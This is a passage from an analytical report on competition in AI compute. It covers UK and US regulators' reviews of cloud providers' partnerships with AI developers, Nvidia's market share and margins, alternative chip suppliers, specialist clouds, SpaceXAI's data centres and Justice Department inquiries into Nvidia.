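The CMA decided that Microsoft's partnership with the French developer Mistral did not qualify as a merger. However, it reasoned that a contract for compute or distribution could confer material influence if it made a developer dependent on the provider, a point it recalled in the Google decision. The CMA did treat Microsoft's hiring of staff from the developer Inflection, together with related agreements, as a merger, which it then cleared. Hiring a developer's team can therefore fall under merger law, while investing billions in a developer may not.

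### Whether merger law can reach these deals

Timing is a serious obstacle because a young developer is unlikely to have much UK turnover when a cloud provider first invests in it, and by the time it has enough, the four months may have passed. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion. If even 1% of that came from the UK, its UK turnover exceeded both the old and new thresholds within six months. The CMA would still need a recent deal that gave an investor a new level of control.

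The CMA's slowness also drew criticism. *Open and shut?*, by the law firm Macfarlanes, noted that the CMA took 15 months to decide that it lacked jurisdiction over Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. The formal inquiry lasted only one day because the CMA did almost all the work before launching it. The delay mattered because the companies changed their terms during it, and the CMA judged the new terms. Macfarlanes speculated that the CMA may have been relieved to avoid a contentious review when the focus was on growth and investment, but thought that the facts supported the decision.

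In the CMA's defence, its inquiry may have prompted the looser terms, a possibility Macfarlanes also raised. If so, OpenAI gained some freedom from Microsoft without a long legal fight. But OpenAI also needed more compute, and the CMA linked the new terms to that demand. Microsoft gave up more of its exclusivity in October 2025 and April 2026, after the CMA had closed the case, which suggests that commercial pressure alone may have been enough to loosen the terms.

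A stronger defence is that the CMA must stay within its powers, however important the deal. Its head of mergers said the Google decision gave "greater clarity for businesses and their investors", Computer Weekly reported. Companies now know that the CMA will treat dependence on a supplier as a possible source of control. It is less clear how much dependence is too much, since the CMA says there is no "bright line" between material influence and de facto control.

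As of June 2026, the CMA's case page, *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023), showed no reopening, though this is evidence about the UK only. The lack of a reopening is not surprising, because the October 2025 and April 2026 agreements left OpenAI freer to buy compute and sell its models elsewhere, which made a finding of de facto control less likely. Even if the April agreement had increased Microsoft's control, the usual four months for acting on it would have ended in August.

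### The cloud investigation and its aftermath

The CMA can also examine a whole market without first finding a merger. It began a market investigation of cloud services in October 2023, and *Cloud services market investigation* (2025) concluded that competition was "not working well". Amazon and Microsoft together accounted for up to 70% of UK customers' spending, according to City AM's *Big tech hits back as CMA flags ‘harmful’ cloud dominance*. Reuters' *Dominance of Amazon and Microsoft in cloud harming competition, UK says* (2025) reported that technical and commercial barriers to switching made the problem worse.

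The CMA's provisional findings, in January 2025, had dealt more directly with AI. The CMA found that Microsoft, Amazon and Google had strong positions in renting out accelerators, and thought that partnerships with developers might play an important role in that market. But it did not find that access to particular AI models was yet a strong reason for customers to choose one cloud over another. This weakens the concern that Microsoft could, at that time, have won many cloud customers by keeping OpenAI's models from rivals.

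The final report recommended that the CMA prioritise investigating whether Amazon and Microsoft had "strategic market status" in cloud services. This designation would let the CMA impose tailored rules on each company. It would also avoid the main difficulty in the merger cases, because it does not depend on one company controlling another.

In March 2026 the CMA decided not to open those investigations for the time being. Amazon and Microsoft had agreed to change their egress fees and make their products work better with other companies' services, according to Computer Weekly's *CMA to launch strategic market status investigation into Microsoft*. In *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions*, the law firm Macfarlanes called the move a surprise that was likely to raise questions about whether the CMA was under-using its new powers. *UK Competition and Markets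 Authority accepts voluntary commitments*, from the law firm Steptoe, was more sympathetic. It described the outcome as consistent with the CMA's preference for negotiated, proportionate solutions and noted that cloud customers can choose from several large suppliers.

In October 2026 the CMA said that Amazon and Microsoft could do more to make switching easier, and it kept the option of a full cloud investigation under review (Reuters' *AWS, Microsoft can do more to address cloud services barriers* (2026)). Cheaper data transfers would help a developer leave a cloud provider, but the developer would still be bound by any take-or-pay commitment and would still need to find spare accelerators elsewhere.

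The CMA has gone further on Microsoft's business software. In May 2026 it began investigating whether to give Microsoft strategic market status, a designation that it said "does not assume wrongdoing" (CMA (2026)). In October it proposed to do so, covering Windows, office software, security software, server operating systems and databases. The CMA also plans to examine whether other AI providers can compete fairly with Microsoft's assistant, Copilot (Woollacott (2026), *Microsoft’s business software practices under scrutiny by UK markets regulator*). This is the CMA's most direct attempt so far to address bundling. A final decision is due by 13 February 2027 (CMA (2026), *Proposed decision*).

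### What two US commissioners accepted

The FTC's staff report on the partnerships was a study, not a merger review, so it could not stop them. When the commissioners voted to release it in January 2025, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak supported publication but dissented from the section on possible effects on competition.

In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), Ferguson valued what the staff had learned from the companies' internal documents. But the staff had spent less than a year studying three partnerships between five companies, which he thought was too little to support broad conclusions about the industry. He called the section drawing such conclusions speculation and advised readers to skip it or read it "with tremendous skepticism".

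Ferguson thought AI might be the greatest challenge yet to the dominance of the big technology firms, and he wanted the FTC to ensure that those firms did not control AI developers in order to weaken that challenge. He also warned that hasty regulation could stifle the technology or drive it abroad.

Holyoak joined Ferguson's statement and also wrote her own, *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2025). She said the report left "no doubt" that Google, Amazon and Microsoft play significant roles in shaping AI markets. She was interested in future work on whether agreements between cloud providers and developers might change consumer products in ways that restrict free speech.

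## Nvidia's position in AI chips and the ways around it

A developer that avoids Amazon, Google and Microsoft will probably still run its models on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia has begun moving into models, but data centre equipment brought in about 93% of its revenue in the quarter to October 2026, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Its reasons for helping or hindering a new developer therefore differ from a cloud provider's.

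### Nvidia's share and its margin

Estimates of Nvidia's share range from about half to about 90%, depending on what they count. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* puts Nvidia's share at about half of the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 and over 66% of the computing capacity. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* measures capacity in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a 2022 model, using the top speed on each chip's specification sheet. The count covers the five largest designers and includes chips not yet installed.

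Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* (November 2026) put Nvidia's share of AI computing power at about three-fifths. Huxiu's *英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻* (2026) put its share of the accelerator market at about 90%, a figure that probably leaves out most of the chips Google and Amazon make for themselves. The higher figure may be the better guide for a newcomer that wants to buy chips outright.

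Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the same quarter, with a gross margin of 74.8% across all its products. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after production costs but before research and other operating expenses. Those expenses were $9.2 billion, leaving operating income of $77.5 billion, or 67% of revenue.

Huxiu puts Nvidia's margin about 20 percentage points above its nearest competitor's. At the same production costs, a margin 20 points lower would make Nvidia's prices about 44% lower. However, any seller can charge more during a shortage, so a high margin does not prove that Nvidia has excluded anyone.

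### Where Nvidia's strength comes from

Nvidia's chips keep delivering more computation per dollar even as their prices rise. The H100 cost $34,000 at release, six times as much as the company's 2016 flagship, but did seventeen times as much computation per dollar. Epoch AI finds that the performance per dollar of leading chips doubles about every 2.5 years. A rival that takes a year to match today's best chip will therefore offer about a quarter less computation per dollar than the newest chip at that time.

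CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, also gives the company an advantage. Developers usually write models in frameworks that can run on several companies' chips. But engineers often tune the most heavily used calculations for one kind of chip, and moving to another means rewriting that code, checking that the results still match and recovering any lost speed.

The cost of rewriting software for other chips depends little on how many chips a developer uses. Suppose the rewrite costs $40 million and the alternative chips are 20% cheaper. A developer that spends $10 billion a year on chips would save $2 billion a year. One that spends $100 million a year would save $20 million and need two years to recover the cost. This helps explain why Google can train Gemini on TPUs and Anthropic can use several kinds of chip, while a smaller company may stay with Nvidia.

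Developers split large models across many chips that constantly exchange results, so slow connections leave expensive chips idle. Nvidia sells the connections and switches as well as the chips, so a competitor has to match the performance of the whole system. Nvidia's latest system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, links 72 GPUs in a single rack.

Nvidia also has a strong claim on scarce manufacturing capacity. An accelerator needs high-bandwidth memory, which comes mostly from three companies, and advanced packaging to join the memory to the processor. TSMC controls most of the packaging capacity. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of both the memory and the packaging in 2025, but only about 12% of the world's advanced processor dies. A new chip designer would therefore have had more trouble getting memory and packaging than getting its processors made.

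Nvidia's supply commitments have risen to $390 billion from $279 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Nvidia's forecasts for the next quarter imply production costs of about $37 billion, so the commitments would cover roughly ten quarters at that rate. The commitments give suppliers a reason to expand but leave less of their output for Nvidia's competitors.

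### How Nvidia could favour some developers

When chips are scarce, Nvidia has to decide which customers get them first. Like a cloud provider with full data centres, it loses little by making one customer wait. A developer that receives a new generation of chips six months late has to train on slower ones or rent the new ones from someone who received them earlier.

Nvidia's investments could influence that choice. Nvidia has invested in OpenAI, and in November 2025 it agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. A stake gives Nvidia a reason to favour a developer and gives the developer more money to spend on chips. Nvidia gets its stake at a discount if it has equipment to spare, as with the cloud providers' circular spending. At a 75% gross margin, $1 billion of equipment costs Nvidia about $250 million to produce.

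In February 2024 Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, told investors that the company did its best to allocate chips fairly. After announcing in September 2025 that it planned to invest in OpenAI, Nvidia said all customers would remain a priority, whether or not Nvidia held a stake in them. Outsiders cannot easily check these claims because Nvidia does not publish its order queue.

Nvidia also has a commercial reason to help newcomers. Google and Amazon buy its chips but are developing their own, so Nvidia benefits from having other customers. In its latest quarter, large cloud and internet companies accounted for $60.1 billion of its data centre revenue. Specialist AI clouds and industrial and enterprise customers accounted for $47.5 billion, nearly three times as much as a year earlier. Its Vera Rubin systems were already shipping to the specialist clouds CoreWeave and Nebius as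 well as to Google, Microsoft and Oracle.

Nvidia therefore seems more likely to disadvantage customers who buy competing chips than to shut out new model developers in general. That could still hurt those developers by keeping the alternatives to Nvidia small and expensive.

### What a firm saves with its own chip

Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion, of which $6 billion is for accelerators. If a firm can get equivalent chips of its own design at half the price, it saves $3 billion, and the total cost falls by 30%, to $7 billion.

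The saving shrinks quickly if the chips are slower. If each does 80% as much work as an Nvidia chip, the firm needs 25% more chips, buildings and power to match the original data centre. Its cost rises to $8.75 billion and its saving falls to 12.5%. If each does less than 70% as much work, buying from Nvidia would be cheaper.

Design costs reduce the saving further. IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made* says designing a cutting-edge AI chip takes a year or longer, and that companies such as Nvidia and AMD have tens of thousands of employees. If the slower chip also costs $1 billion to design, the firm's total rises to $9.75 billion, which eliminates almost all the saving.

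Large firms can spread that design cost over many data centres. A firm that needs only one $1 billion data centre would save at most $300 million on it, much less than the cost of designing the chip. It might also pay more per chip for a small production run. If its discount on chips were 30% instead of 50%, its saving on the data centre would fall from 30% to 18%, before counting design costs.

The saving goes first to the firm that owns the design. A developer that rents TPUs from Google benefits only if Google charges less, and Google has little reason to pass on much of the saving while compute is scarce.

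### Chips from other companies

Developers have several ways to reduce their dependence on Nvidia, but most of them create another dependence:

| Route | Who can use it | Main remaining dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Google TPU | Google Cloud customers and some direct buyers | Google, which sells Gemini |
| Amazon Trainium | Mainly Amazon's cloud customers | Amazon, which sells Nova and Ergo |
| AMD accelerator | Anyone with the money and suitable software | AMD, which is not a frontier developer |
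| Custom chip designed with Broadcom | Companies with very large orders | Broadcom and its manufacturers |
| Specialist cloud | Anyone who can pay for available capacity | Usually Nvidia |

Google's TPUs are the largest alternative to Nvidia's chips. You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* estimates that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with the combined computing power of 2 million H100s, twice the previous quarter's total. For comparison, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 were equivalent to about 20 million H100s.

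Google now sells TPUs as well as renting them out. Anthropic plans to use up to a million TPUs, according to Peake's *AI Chip Architectures*. A developer that owns its TPUs can put them in its own data centre, where Google cannot take the capacity back when a contract ends. But the developer will still need Google for software support and the next generation of chips.

Amazon's Trainium has also reached frontier scale. Peake reports that Anthropic runs Claude on over a million Trainium chips. Many are at a site in New Carlisle, Indiana, that Epoch AI describes as the largest known AI data centre, with the computing power of about 700,000 H100s and capital costs of $35 billion. Amazon has begun selling chips to outside customers, Huxiu reports, but it owns Anthropic's main Trainium sites. Anthropic doesn't need Nvidia's chips at these sites, but it depends on Amazon, which sells competing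 models.

AMD comes closest to solving both problems, because it sells chips to anyone and does not run a large cloud business. OpenAI and Meta have each committed to six gigawatts of its chips. But AMD is still much smaller than Nvidia. Huxiu put AMD's quarterly data centre revenue at $6.7 billion, compared with Nvidia's $107.6 billion in the quarter to October. AMD also gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares at a nominal price as OpenAI met purchase targets, and a new developer would struggle to get similar terms.

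Large developers can also design a chip with Broadcom, as OpenAI has done. This gives them more control over the design and lets them avoid buying chips from a company that makes competing models. However, the chip still needs scarce memory and packaging, and only a very large order is likely to justify the design cost. Such projects can help OpenAI bargain with Nvidia, but most newcomers can't undertake them.

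Huxiu counts about 150 startups working on more than 200 other chip designs, often for inference. According to Jon Peddie Research's *Too many AI chips, too few customers* (2026), investors have put over $31 billion into AI chip suppliers, but the number of customers has not grown to match. One exception is Cerebras, which runs inference for OpenAI. Inference should be easier to move away from Nvidia than training, since a developer can move one finished model at a time. Even so, Chen (2026) reports in *Nvidia reportedly tightens grip on AI inference market despite growing competition* that Nvidia's dominance has been extending into inference.

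### Specialist clouds

Specialist clouds such as CoreWeave and Nebius rent out accelerators but do not compete in frontier models. They give AI developers an alternative to Amazon, Microsoft and Google, but they mostly use Nvidia's chips, so they do little to reduce developers' dependence on Nvidia.

Specialist clouds are also a fairly small part of the market. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The rest included specialist clouds, Chinese companies and SpaceXAI.

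Epoch AI tentatively estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the frontier teams at Google and Meta had access to less than half of the world's compute at the end of 2025. Much of the rest ran smaller models, recommendation systems and other kinds of AI. In principle, a newcomer could obtain a large amount of it by outbidding those users.

That opening may be narrowing. OpenAI and Anthropic probably accounted for 15–20% of operational compute at the end of 2025. If their compute grew a third faster than the world's each year, their share would double in about two and a half years. They are also customers of specialist clouds, and Anthropic added CoreWeave as a supplier in April 2026. By May, hourly GPU rental prices had risen about 30% since the start of the year.

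### SpaceXAI as a test case

Elon Musk founded SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, in 2023, and it is now part of his rocket company, SpaceX. SpaceXAI rented computing capacity from Oracle until at least 2024, but it also built two large data centres of its own in Memphis, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2.

By the end of 2025 the two sites had the computing power of about 550,000 H100s, less than a third of OpenAI's estimated 1.7 million but enough for frontier training. Epoch AI lists the company's Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run. A newcomer had reached that scale in about two years without depending on Amazon, Google or Microsoft for most of its compute.

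xAI still depended on Nvidia, whose GPUs fill the Colossus sites, and it needed a great deal of money. At New Carlisle's cost per unit of compute, the two sites would have cost about $27 billion, and probably more because Nvidia's chips are expensive. Musk can raise that much more easily than almost any other founder. The case is therefore strong evidence that cloud providers cannot block every newcomer, but weak evidence that an ordinary startup could do the same.

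In 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 has the computing power of about 300,000 H100s, more than half of the two sites' combined total at the end of 2025. Epoch AI thinks Anthropic may be paying a large premium.

The rental makes entry look less risky because it shows that a developer can recover some of its data centre costs while compute is scarce.

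The deal is less encouraging for competition between models. Compute that a newcomer built to challenge the leading developers is now rented to one of them. SpaceX apparently expects to earn more from renting that capacity to Anthropic than from using it for its own models. But it has not left the model market, and it plans to expand Colossus 2 to the equivalent of about 1.4 million H100s.

The deal gives Anthropic another supplier, but not an independent one, because SpaceX now sells both compute and models, as Amazon, Google and Microsoft do. SpaceX could want the capacity back for its own models when the contract ends. Nvidia has sold the chips regardless of which developer uses them.

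### The Justice Department's competition inquiries

The US Justice Department has been looking into three matters involving Nvidia, according to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). Much of the public information comes from unnamed sources, and the department declined to comment on the Hugging Face deal.

The broadest inquiry, which began under President Joe Biden, covers Nvidia's deals, its stakes in other companies and how it sells chips, including whether it has pressured buyers. The concern is that a dominant supplier could use delivery times, prices or investments to discourage customers from trying other chips. Competitors would then sell too few chips to bring down their costs or improve their software. To show this, the department would need evidence that Nvidia treated customers differently because they bought elsewhere. A long wait alone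 would not be enough, since nearly all customers want more chips than they can get.

Groq, a possible competitor to Nvidia, designed chips for inference. Nvidia paid about $20 billion to license its technology and hire its top executives. In September 2026 reports emerged that the department was examining whether Nvidia had structured the deal this way to avoid a merger review. If so, Nvidia may have gained much of the benefit of an acquisition without the usual scrutiny. The licence was non-exclusive, so Groq could still offer the technology to others, but losing its leaders made it a weaker competitor. The CMA treated a similar arrangement, Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's staff, as a merger.

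In September 2026, Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion. Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share open models and data, and officials have asked whether the deal would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use it to hurt rivals. Tom's Hardware's *Dept of Justice reportedly probes Nvidia* notes that the purchase could secure a distribution channel for Nvidia's own products.

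Nvidia could, for example, make its own models easier to find or give better support to models that run on its chips. It has promised to keep the platform open. Developers could publish their models elsewhere, since anyone can copy open weights when the licence allows it. But a little-known developer would lose more by leaving than Moonshot or Alibaba would, as with the cloud catalogues.

According to reports in late October, the wider investigation and the questions about Hugging Face were continuing. By early December 2026, the department did not appear to have announced a competition case against Nvidia or a decision on either deal. Nvidia expects to complete the Hugging Face purchase in the first half of 2027, so the department still has time to seek changes or try to block it. Nvidia also faces a separate antitrust investigation in France.

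Nvidia's other legal troubles have little to do with entry into AI. Digital Journal's *Nvidia faces US accounting probe amid deepening turmoil* (2026) reported an accounting investigation in November, amid scrutiny of Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company. US authorities have investigated Megaspeed over suspected shipments of restricted AI chips to China. A finding against Nvidia over its financial disclosures or compliance with export controls would not establish that it had harmed competition.
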